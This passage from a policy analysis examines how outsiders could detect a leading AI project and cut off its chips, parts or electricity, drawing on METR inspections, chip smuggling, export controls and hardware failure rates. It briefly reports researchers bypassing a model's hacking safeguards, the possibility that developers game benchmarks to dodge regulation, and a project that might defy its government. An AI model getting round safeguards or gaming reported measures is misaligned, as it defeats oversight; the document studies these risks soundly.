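Outsiders could learn that a project is pulling ahead without waiting for an official disclosure. Intelligence services could recruit employees or break into a developer's systems, employees could speak out on their own, and inspectors could examine the models directly.

Intelligence services could probably shorten the delay most when a project is hiding something. No public record shows how quickly they learn about unreleased models, so any figure would be a guess. The governments whose companies matter most to an American project are American allies, so they would have to spy on an ally's most valuable companies. Even if they succeeded, they might hesitate to show the evidence to other governments and suppliers, because that could expose their source.

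Warnings from staff can come out within days, and some staff have already spoken out. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). Another insider, Marks, said publicly that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). California's law also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. But outsiders have to take an employee's word if the employee cannot publish internal data, and governments may not listen. When insiders raised similar alarms in February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) found that the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress".

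Inspectors can see a lab's internal data. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between March and June 2026. METR then spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR published a week after it finished.

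METR's inspectors had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted with some surprise in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but the visit changed their minds. Publication came 12 weeks after the visit began, and having permanent inspectors on site could eliminate most of that delay.

Inspectors can share less than they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep confidential anything that might help other developers move faster, which is reasonable, since publishing a better training method would spread it. METR could still state its main conclusions, but a government asked to halt billions of dollars of chip sales would have to take them largely on trust. Anthropic also let METR in voluntarily,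 and a project with something to hide could refuse.

### When everyone sees the same evidence

Even with better access, outsiders would have to judge how fast a project was pulling ahead. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If its rivals kept to the old pace, a project moving at 1.5 times that pace would gain six months on them in a year, and one moving at 2.8 times that pace would gain almost 22 months. Outsiders might tolerate a six-month gain but treat a 22-month gain as an emergency.

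Anthropic described the speed-up from AI differently in public and in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. These figures are nearly the same, but "less than two" sounds more reassuring than "about two".

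People who accept the figures disagree about what comes next. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, less than a year away. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects overall progress to lag behind its figures on agent use, because other bottlenecks remain. Kwa, who works at METR, acknowledged when he modelled Anthropic's figures that researchers there disagree about how much an increase in code output speeds up research.

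Outsiders would also have to distinguish a fast project from a leading one. METR measured how much one company had accelerated, but OpenAI was reporting rapid gains at the same time. To establish that either was pulling ahead, outsiders would need comparable measurements from both, which do not exist yet. OpenAI counts how many delegated tasks its agents complete, while Anthropic estimates how much of its research Claude leads, partly from Claude's own ratings.

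OpenAI says the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. If every developer had to use the same measure, governments could agree in advance on the level that would trigger a response, and would have less to argue about when a project reached it. But the developers would supply the numbers, and Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, told Axios that companies could game benchmarks to get around regulation.

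## Whether outsiders could agree on a cutoff and enforce it

Once outsiders believe that a project is pulling ahead, some of them have to refuse to supply it, and how many depends on the input. One firm or government can act alone at a chokepoint, such as the supply of EUV machines. A *dispersed input* comes from many suppliers, so outsiders need a coalition, which can fail even if most of the industry joins.

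Suppose a project uses 10% of the world's output of some component, and suppliers with 80% of that output agree to refuse it. The remaining suppliers still make 20% of world output, which is twice what the project needs. The project can outbid their existing customers, who can then buy from the coalition instead, so the project pays more but nobody runs short.

If the coalition controls a share *c* of world output and the project needs a share *u*, the project runs short only when the remaining share, 1 − *c*, is less than *u*. The unmet fraction of its need is then 1 − (1 − *c*)/*u*.

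| Project's need | Coalition's share | Output outside the coalition | Unmet need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | None |
| 10% | 95% | 5% | Half |
| 10% | 99% | 1% | Nine-tenths |
| 30% | 80% | 20% | A third |
| 30% | 95% | 5% | Five-sixths |

A coalition has more power over a very large project, because suppliers that haven't joined cannot make enough to meet the project's needs. Outsiders who waited for a project to grow would need fewer partners but have less time to act.

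The same arithmetic makes some apparent chokepoints look weaker. South Korea's government could stop most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, but Micron's 18% would still cover a project that used a tenth of world supply. If TSMC refused to make a project's processors, the other 10% of advanced production would be just enough in quantity but not in practice, because engineers have to redesign a chip before a different company's factory can make it. The formula treats all suppliers' products as interchangeable, so it understates the power of a supplier whose product is hard to replace.

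### Defectors and smugglers

A coalition that causes a shortage gives its members a reason to leave, because the project would pay very well for the missing supplies. In the second row of the table, the project gets half of what it needs, and a member with 5% of world output could supply the other half alone. Governments may also leave the cutoff to others, since a slower project makes them all safer, including those that kept selling to it.

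Research on economic sanctions suggests that keeping a coalition together is harder than forming one. In 2000, the political scientist Daniel Drezner tried to explain why sanctions had seemed to work less often when more countries cooperated. His statistical tests suggested that the problem was enforcement, because countries reached agreements and then backslid unless an international organisation supported the sanctions. Using a larger set of cases, Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan found in 2009 that multilateral sanctions actually succeed more often than unilateral ones. Extra partners therefore probably help if they keep their promises.

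Chip smuggling to China is the best-measured leak in the AI supply chain. The United States has barred China from buying the most advanced chips since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

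Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which describe diverted chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. The analysts assumed that such sources cover about a quarter of all diversion, allowed for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and got 530,000. The second multiplied the number of resellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gave 700,000. The rough agreement is encouraging, but the detection rate used in the first method is largely a guess, based partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 169,000 for the same year. The CNAS and Epoch AI estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

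The largest alleged schemes ran through established companies. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Trade records suggest a large leak through Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026) studied six months of government records and considers its count of diverted chips almost certainly too low.

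Leaks on this scale could have supplied one leading company at the end of 2025, when all the chips smuggled until then had about as much computing power as the American developer xAI owned. But the largest buyers now need far more. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, so one month of those shipments matched everything that smugglers had moved in two years. Smuggling has also grown, however, and Epoch AI's central estimates imply that it tripled between 2024 and 2025. Chinese law helped the smugglers by allowing the resale of chips that are under American export controls, and a project with its own government's support could expect similar help.

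Chinese companies can also get computing power legally. They can generally rent chips in data centres outside China, so a cutoff aimed at one project would have to cover cloud companies as well as chip sellers. The United States also loosened its own controls after President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. The H200 has about the same raw computing power as the H100, so the rule could let more computing power into China than smuggling had.

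Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes from the grey market and gaps in enforcement that people will get round any single point of control. That is a reasonable judgement about controls that have to last for years. A six-month cutoff would be harder to evade, because smugglers need time to set up front companies and find suppliers.

### Eleven months to align three allies

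The controls on chipmaking equipment show how long governments can take to agree. The United States imposed its controls in 2022 and persuaded Japan and the Netherlands, the other main sources of advanced tools, to follow in 2023.

| Date | Step | Time since the US rules |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The US restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China | |
| 27 January 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands agree to restrict tools | 16 weeks |
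| 23 May 2023 | Japan issues its rules | 7½ months |
| 30 June 2023 | The Netherlands issues its rules | Almost 9 months |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan's rules take effect | 9½ months |
| September 2023 | The Dutch rules take effect | Almost 11 months |

CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* describes the American decision to restrict exports first as a gamble that could have backfired badly if Japanese and Dutch companies had taken over the sales that American companies gave up. They did not, but the agreement was loose. Some officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because the governments had yet to settle some details. When Japan published its rules, it denied that it was aligning itself with the United States. The rules put no limits on re-exporting the equipment, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect*.

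Chinese chipmakers used the delay to stock up on new machines before the controls took effect. In the third quarter of 2023, China's imports of chipmaking equipment were 93% higher than a year earlier, and its imports of lithography machines had risen nearly fourfold, according to TechNode's *China's imports of chip-making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023). Taipei Times (2024) reported that lithography imports from the Netherlands reached $1.1 billion in December 2023, up almost 1,000% on a year earlier, as buyers tried to beat restrictions that began in January.

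In the 18-month example, outsiders took three months to agree and act. If they took 11 months instead, the whole chain would last 20 months and miss the deadline. Governments would presumably move faster in an emergency. But the 11-month case was easy in other ways, since it involved only three governments, all allies, and none wanted to protect the target. Negotiation took less than four of the 11 months, and writing the rules and bringing them into force took the rest.

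### Whether rivals would unite against a leader

Competing AI projects would find it harder to cooperate than allied governments do. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo doubts that the projects behind the leader would unite against it. The second- to tenth-placed projects could in principle combine to beat the first, but weaker states usually don't unite against the strongest one, though they could. Kokotajlo expects some projects to form two or three blocs of about equal strength.

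Kokotajlo also thinks that such a coalition would leak its discoveries to the leader, which would use them along with its own. Thousands of organisations would struggle to keep their discoveries secret, though a single company can. A coalition with enough political power to stop the leaks could shut the leader down instead.

Paul Christiano replied that the coalition would look much like the existing world economy, in which companies pay to use one another's innovations. A leader that refused to sell its own would earn less, and so could buy less hardware and technology from others. Kokotajlo answered that investors or a government could support a secretive project for several years. He later decided he had overestimated how easily a leader could keep its lead while everyone's progress was speeding up, but this did not concern his doubts about coalitions.

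Chokepoints remove much of the need for outsiders to agree on a cutoff. A supplier with the whole market needs no partners, so ASML can withhold a lithography machine without consulting the leader's rivals. Those rivals would have to pool their research to overtake the leader, and Kokotajlo himself thinks a coalition to share research would be harder to form than one to run an embargo.

A single supplier is also easier to pressure. Weeks before the Dutch restrictions began, ASML cancelled shipments of some of its best machines to China at the US government's request. A request to one company can therefore block sales to a Chinese project sooner than a new law can. But if Washington wanted an American project to succeed, it could press the supplier to keep shipping machines. A supplier acting alone would also bear all the lost sales and any retaliation.

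To cut off only the leading project, TSMC would also need chip designers and cloud companies to promise not to pass its chips on to that project, or it would have to stop supplying them too. Holding them to those promises would bring back the problem of enforcing a coalition, and ending their supply would hurt the leader's rivals as much as the leader.

### The Fable 5 directive

In June 2026 the US government did act alone, and it took less than a day. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and a small group of trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. The US government then learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

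According to an official cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the administration first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to suspend access to Fable and Mythos for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says that the department gave it 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) had reported the shutdown by 12:25 the next morning, about seven hours after the letter arrived.

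The government could move this fast because it already had a suitable legal power. It did not publish the order, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get an export licence, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and its authority to do so was uncertain, because foreigners' use of American software over the internet has not traditionally counted as an export.

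The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. The government did not need to settle the argument before acting, and Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than go to court.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited set of users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then the company had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and had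 promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. DW describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the withdrawal to commitments of this kind.

This is good evidence that a host government can reduce the time needed to agree on and carry out a cutoff from months to hours. The government needed no other country's consent, and at first it did not exempt allies. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

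This case is no evidence about the time to bind, because the government withheld no physical input. Anthropic kept its chips and electricity, and the order, as the company described it, did not require it to stop training its next model. The order worked because Anthropic obeyed it. A project that expected to become more powerful than the government might not obey, and officials would then have to cut off its electricity or send in the police. They might need a different law for that, since export controls cover foreign buyers and foreign nationals, not an American utility supplying an American data centre.

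Foreign customers were soon offered alternatives. The next day, the Chinese developer Z.ai released a model that anyone could download and run, and Lawfare describes similar announcements from Brazil and Japan. These models may not have been as good, but a customer who can accept a slightly worse substitute is hard to cut off, and so is an AI project that can accept slightly worse components.

### Agreements made in advance

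Outsiders could save time by negotiating before an emergency. They would need to agree on what would trigger a cutoff and who decides that the trigger has occurred. The closest precedent is COCOM, the committee through which Western governments coordinated restrictions on technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. It was a standing body, so its members did not have to build a new coalition for each restriction.

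The most ambitious proposals are for a collective off switch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends that governments build the technical means, laws and institutions to halt dangerous AI development before they decide whether to use them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty that would limit the size of training runs and put large collections of AI chips under monitoring. Under such a treaty, the host state would take part in the cutoff, so outsiders would have the fastest levers as well as the slow ones. But no government has adopted either of these researchers' proposals.

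Britain has proposed a much milder agreement. In a statement of 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. So far only Britain is committed, and only to seeking an agreement. Even if every G20 member signed, the outline would not oblige them to withhold chips or power from a project that broke the rules. The disclosures and independent checks could still help outsiders notice a problem sooner.

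An agreement between the United States and China would matter most, because they host most of the world's AI computing capacity. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* welcomed the prospect of talks in July 2026 as a way out of an escalating conflict. Axios reported in September that the two governments would hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. When the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. The two countries have committed to talk, but neither has promised to restrain its own leading project or to stop supplying anyone else's.

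None of these plans would yet shorten the time it takes to agree on a cutoff. Even a firm promise to cut off supplies would have saved less than four of the 11 months in 2022 and 2023, because Japan and the Netherlands spent the rest writing their rules and bringing them into force. To act as fast as the Commerce Department did, supplier governments would have to draft those rules in advance and give a minister the power to apply them to a named customer by letter.

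## How long installed AI compute keeps working without new supplies

The time to bind depends partly on how long installed compute keeps working after shipments stop. This varies greatly with what outsiders withhold. In a *chip cutoff*, the project gets no new AI chips but can still buy other parts and hire outside technicians. In a *parts cutoff*, it also loses access to those parts and technicians, so it has only its own staff and whatever is already on site. In a *power cutoff*, it loses electricity and fuel.

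### Interruptions and dead chips

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of these stops to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' high-bandwidth memory. Software bugs, network equipment and maintenance caused most of the others, and power supplies caused only three.

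An interruption did not necessarily mean that a chip had failed permanently. Meta's chips worked in step, so even a temporary fault could stop the whole job until the software restarted it from a saved copy. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days. Meta did not report how many chips failed permanently, so 220 is best read as an upper limit on the number lost to these two causes.

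Most errors recorded on other clusters did not kill a chip. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a ByteDance system that detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 chips, or about four per chip. The cluster still spent 97% of its time on useful training. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines 855 days of records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Delta's 848 A40 and A100 chips logged 63,253 errors, about 75 each. More than half were memory errors of a single type, and one chip produced 99% of those. Staff usually fixed a server by restarting it, which took 0.3 hours on average, and servers were available 99.5% of the time. Delta's 320 newer H100s logged only 112 errors in their first months, but they were lightly used.

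The Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee gives a better idea of how many chips have lasting faults. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) followed its 27,756 V100 chips from January 2020 to May 2022 and counted double-bit errors, in which two bits in the same piece of memory flip, which the hardware can detect but not correct. Only 112 chips (0.4%) had any. Operators retired 11 of the 33 chips that had more than one. The monthly number of errors stayed roughly steady, so the memory showed no sign of wearing out. But chips that had worked harder over their lives were more likely to have errors, and AI developers work their chips very hard. The study also covers only memory errors, so it cannot show how many chips survived.

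The best survival data come from Summit's predecessor, Titan, which ran for almost seven years. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 19,319 of Titan's GPUs installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22%) failed in one of two ways that often led to replacement, and failures peaked when the GPUs were about three and a half years old. The usual cause was a faulty resistor on the circuit board.

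Without new supplies, Titan would probably have lost more than 22%. The machine had room for about 19,000 chips, but more than 30,000 were used in it over time, so its operators must have removed thousands that had not yet failed in either way. Titan also shows why relying on short studies is risky. Nobody watching the chips for 54 days in their first year could have predicted that a cheap component would start making them fail two or three years later.

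### A chip cutoff wears a project down over years

A pessimistic estimate for a chip cutoff assumes that all 220 of Meta's chip and memory faults were permanent. They affected 1.34% of the chips in 54 days, or 9.1% a year. If that rate stays constant, the fraction of chips still working after *t* years is *e*^(−0.091*t*), and half still work after about 7.6 years (0.693/0.091).

Newer data from Meta suggest a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with 3.8 in the Llama 3 run. Of 678 interruptions, 155 came from high-bandwidth memory and 50 from faulty chips. If each server held eight chips, these two kinds of fault affected about 3.2% of chips a year. Meta had fixed some causes of chip failure and was isolating malfunctioning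 chips faster.

The same paper also projects a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, which implies nearly three times as many interruptions per chip as its other figure. If chips and memory caused the same share of these interruptions, the annual rate would again be about 9%. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, cites an estimate in between, of one failure every 30 minutes for a cluster of that size. A range of 3% to 9% a year therefore seems reasonable for chips in their first few years, though it is probably too high because it counts every fault as permanent.

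At those rates, a project would have 91% to 97% of its chips after one year and 64% to 85% after five. During a chip cutoff, its technicians could still replace any other parts that broke. In the earlier example, a project with a million chips lost its deliveries in month 12 of 18 and took 6.9 months to do six months' work. Lost growth caused that delay of about 27 days, and losing 9% of its chips a year to wear would add only six more.

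AI chips probably last longer than many people believe. *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, by the software engineer Goedecke, traces the claim that they last "three years at the most" to an investor's tweet quoting an anonymous Google architect, who had apparently given the estimate in a paid interview. Goedecke found better evidence for longer lives. Google has said that it runs eight-year-old chips of its own design at full utilisation, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. In the coolest third of each cabinet on the Titan supercomputer, over 95% of chips were still working after three years. After six years, survival in that third ranged from just over 60% to over 90%, depending on how close the chips were to the cold air.

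Companies replace chips after a few years, but often because newer ones are better. According to figures Goedecke cites, a B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. A company with a fixed electricity supply could therefore get two and a half times as much computing by replacing its A100s, even if they all still worked. Oak Ridge retired Titan for a similar reason.

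Companies replace their chips after three or four years, but during a chip cutoff the project would keep its old ones because it could not get better ones. Those chips would do as much work as before, while its rivals upgraded. An economically obsolete chip can still be good enough to train a dangerous model, particularly if the project's software is improving. Outsiders who base their plans on the usual replacement period would therefore expect the cutoff to stop the project much sooner than it would.

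### A parts cutoff depends on how much one fault takes out

AI chips work in groups, and a project that cannot repair a group may lose the whole group when one chip fails. If any fault retires all *n* chips in a group, the group fails at *n* times the rate of a single chip. The table shows how long it would take to lose half the chips at the two rates from Meta's training runs. Many of Nvidia's recent racks hold 72 chips in 18 trays of four.

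| What one fault retires | Half lost at 9.1% a year | Half lost at 3.2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 7.6 years | 22 years |
| A tray of 4 chips | 23 months | 5½ years |
| A server with 8 chips | 11½ months | 2.7 years |
| A rack of 72 chips | 39 days | 3.6 months |

The 22-year figure is only a calculation, since no AI chip has run for that long. The table also applies fault rates from eight-chip servers to racks of newer chips, which may be more or less reliable.

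Operators do take whole servers out of service today. In *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy*, Belotti and Chang (2025) describe how their company, Modal, handles faults in the more than 20,000 chips it rents from cloud providers. When one chip in a server becomes unhealthy, Modal stops using the entire server, then reinstalls its software or gives it up. Modal could try to isolate and reset the chip, but finds that too complicated and unreliable. This makes sense for a company that can rent another server within minutes. A project cut off from new supplies would have more reason to isolate the faulty chip and keep using the rest of the server.

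The project's staff could repair some broken servers with working chips from others. If eight servers each have one dead chip, they contain 56 working chips, enough to make seven complete servers. If staff could salvage every working chip, the project would lose only the chips that had died, as in the first row of the table. In practice, some chips would break in the process, and a project might lack the tools or the manufacturer's diagnostic software. At the higher fault rate, even swapping only whole trays between racks would extend the time to lose half the chips from 39 days to almost two years.

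The project could also replace dead chips with the spares it keeps for temporary faults. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on 800 chips and found that it needed 20% more chips as spares to cover such faults if recovery took 40 minutes, but only 5% if it took five minutes. At a failure rate of 9% a year, a 5% reserve would keep the project at full strength for about six months and a 20% reserve for two years. If each fault retired an eight-chip server, the 5% reserve would last only 25 days and the 20% reserve three months.

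Software can route work around failed chips. Google connects its AI chips, called TPUs, through switches that redirect beams of light. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), its scheduler can combine blocks of 64 chips from anywhere in a machine of 9,216, so the other blocks can keep working when one breaks. Salpekar and colleagues divided a training job into several copies, so that when a chip failed, only the copy that contained it had to restart. In a test with 98,000 chips, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. A project that adopted the method during a cutoff could lose a third of its chips and still train faster than before.

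These measures would probably keep a well-staffed project far from the worst rows of the table. In the 18-month example, suppose outsiders cut off chips and parts in month 12. If each fault retired a server, the project would need 8.9 months to do its last six months' work, a delay of almost three months. If each fault retired a 72-chip rack, the project would never finish, because all its racks would fail after completing about a quarter of that work. With perfect salvage, the delay would be hardly longer than if outsiders cut off only chips.

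There is less evidence about dependence on outside technicians. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, where many failures needed repair by the vendor. If those rates refer to servers, and no broken server returned to service, half the servers would be out of use in 14 to 34 months. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips in which repair times depended mainly on when outside engineers could service the chips. Users had reserved extra capacity in case of disruptions.

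Manufacturers also help to fix design faults, which matters most for new equipment. After Meta began using AMD's MI350X chips alongside Nvidia's, it found new kinds of memory faults and silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong answers without reporting an error. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the rate of training failures has more than halved from its peak as engineers resolved these problems. In the 32,000-chip job, a bug in the built-in software of some storage drives prevented them from saving data. A project that lost its suppliers' support just after installing a new generation of chips might have to find and fix such bugs alone, or do without the affected machines.

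### Pumps, cables and an underwater data centre

The equipment around the chips seldom stops a training run today. Cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions in the 32,000-chip job. But those figures come from sites with regular maintenance, so they are weak evidence of what would happen after two years without it.

Cooling is probably the weakest point. Liquid-cooled servers need pumps to move coolant past the chips, which overheat and shut down within minutes if the flow stops. Pump seals and bearings typically wear out after a few years. Staff must also clean the filters and check the coolant for corrosion and bacteria several times a year. Most sites have spare pumps, so one failure would not matter much, but identical pumps of the same age could fail in quick succession. Server fans usually have a rated life of six to eight years.

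Poor cooling slows chips down before it stops them. Belotti and Chang saw chips at one cloud provider reach 94°C and slow to about half their normal speed. Even in Meta's well-cooled Llama 3 cluster, performance varied by 1% to 2% over the day with the outdoor temperature. A project with failing pumps could therefore run more slowly, or switch off some servers to keep the others cool.

Network equipment fails less often than chips, but one failure can disconnect many chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and switches and 0.051% of the switches failed each month, or less than 1% of each a year. Power supplies and optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light, are small and easy to stockpile. Servers also normally have more power supplies than they need.

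A large electrical transformer is much harder to replace. It can last 30 or 40 years, and fewer than one in a hundred fails in a typical year, but a new one can take two to four years to arrive. If one failed and the project had no spare, it could lose the use of much of a site for the rest of the cutoff. The batteries that cover brief power failures last about five years if they are lead-acid and ten or more if they are lithium-ion. When they wear out, the site keeps running but becomes more vulnerable to grid interruptions.

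In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed steel cylinder of servers off the Orkney Islands in Scotland and ran them for just over two years with nobody able to reach them. It reported that six of the 855 servers failed, compared with eight of 135 in a similar group on land, so the failure rate underwater was about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft suspected that the servers lasted longer because the dry nitrogen in the cylinder prevented corrosion and because nobody bumped into them.

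The experiment is good evidence that servers can run for two years without repairs, and that some human maintenance may even do harm. It is weaker evidence about AI data centres. Microsoft's servers used ordinary processors and drew about 0.3 kilowatts each, while a server with eight H100s can draw 10 kilowatts. Seawater cooled them, and their power came by cable from the shore. An AI project would also need much more of its equipment to work together. But it would have staff on site, and could eventually have robots to help them.

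### A power cutoff takes effect within days

When the grid fails, batteries keep most data centres running for five to fifteen minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours' fuel on site, and operators commonly keep enough for one to four days. Because a training run can resume from a saved copy after a power cut, a developer may build a training site without generators, and that site would stop within minutes of losing grid power.

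The project could make its fuel last longer by running fewer chips. Two days' fuel at full load would last up to 20 days at a tenth of the load, although generators are less efficient when lightly loaded. This could keep an important model running on a few chips while the project's leaders negotiated, but it would not help much with a large training run because the total amount of computing would be no greater.

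Even with regular fuel deliveries, backup generators are a poor long-term substitute for the grid. Many need an oil change after 250 to 500 hours, or about ten days to three weeks, of continuous running. A small set of generators would also have more trouble than the grid absorbing the sudden power swings of large training runs, unless the project added batteries or changed its software to smooth them out. In Meta's Llama 3 cluster, thousands of chips sometimes paused or restarted together, instantly changing the site's power use by tens of megawatts. Meta found that these swings strained the grid.

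On-site power plants would help only while their fuel lasted. Gas turbines draw their fuel from a pipeline, and few sites store much gas, so closing a valve would usually stop them within hours. Solar panels need no fuel and last for decades, but a project would need a very large area of them, and the grid batteries that would supply power at night typically store only about four hours of output.

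Nuclear reactors are the main exception. American reactors usually refuel every 18 to 24 months, so a fuel cutoff would come, on average, 9 to 12 months before the next refuelling. Operators can stretch the fuel a little further by reducing power. A foreign supplier of nuclear fuel would therefore have almost no short-term leverage over a project with its own reactor. The host state would still have a lot, because its regulator could order the reactor to shut down. American safety rules also require reactors to be connected to the grid, even if all their output goes to a neighbouring data centre.

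A power cutoff leaves the chips intact, so the project can restart when the electricity returns. Outsiders can therefore credibly offer to undo the harm, which makes a cutoff useful for compelling a project to stop something. For the same reason, they must keep the power off for as long as they want the project stopped. A project with data centres in several countries could move its work elsewhere unless all the host governments took part.

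### How long each cutoff would take

The ranges below show when a project would lose half of its installed computing capacity. A smaller loss could also matter if a deadline were close.

| Cutoff | What fails first | Time to lose half the capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | AI chips and their memory | 5 to 15 years | Data for the first few years, inference after that |
| Chips, parts and outside technicians | Servers with one dead component, then cooling | 1 to 4 years | Measured fault rates, but inferred repairs |
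| Electricity and fuel, no backup | Grid supply | Minutes | Design figures for batteries |
| Electricity and fuel, diesel backup | Generators, when the tanks run dry | 12 hours to 4 days | Design figures for fuel storage |
| Nuclear fuel, with a reactor on site | The reactor, at its next refuelling | Up to about 2 years | Normal refuelling intervals |

For a chip cutoff, the lower end of the range allows for a hidden defect like Titan's, and the upper end assumes that many of the faults Meta recorded were not permanent. The range for a parts cutoff is the least certain, because no large AI data centre is known to have run for years without its suppliers. The lower end, one year, assumes that most faults put a server permanently out of use. The upper end, four years, assumes that technicians salvage parts skilfully and that the cooling does not fail widely. If the project also lost its own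 technicians, its compute could last less than one year.

Only a power cutoff could halve a project's computing capacity within a six-month deadline, unless the project was remarkably bad at repairs.

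## How quickly past supply cutoffs took effect

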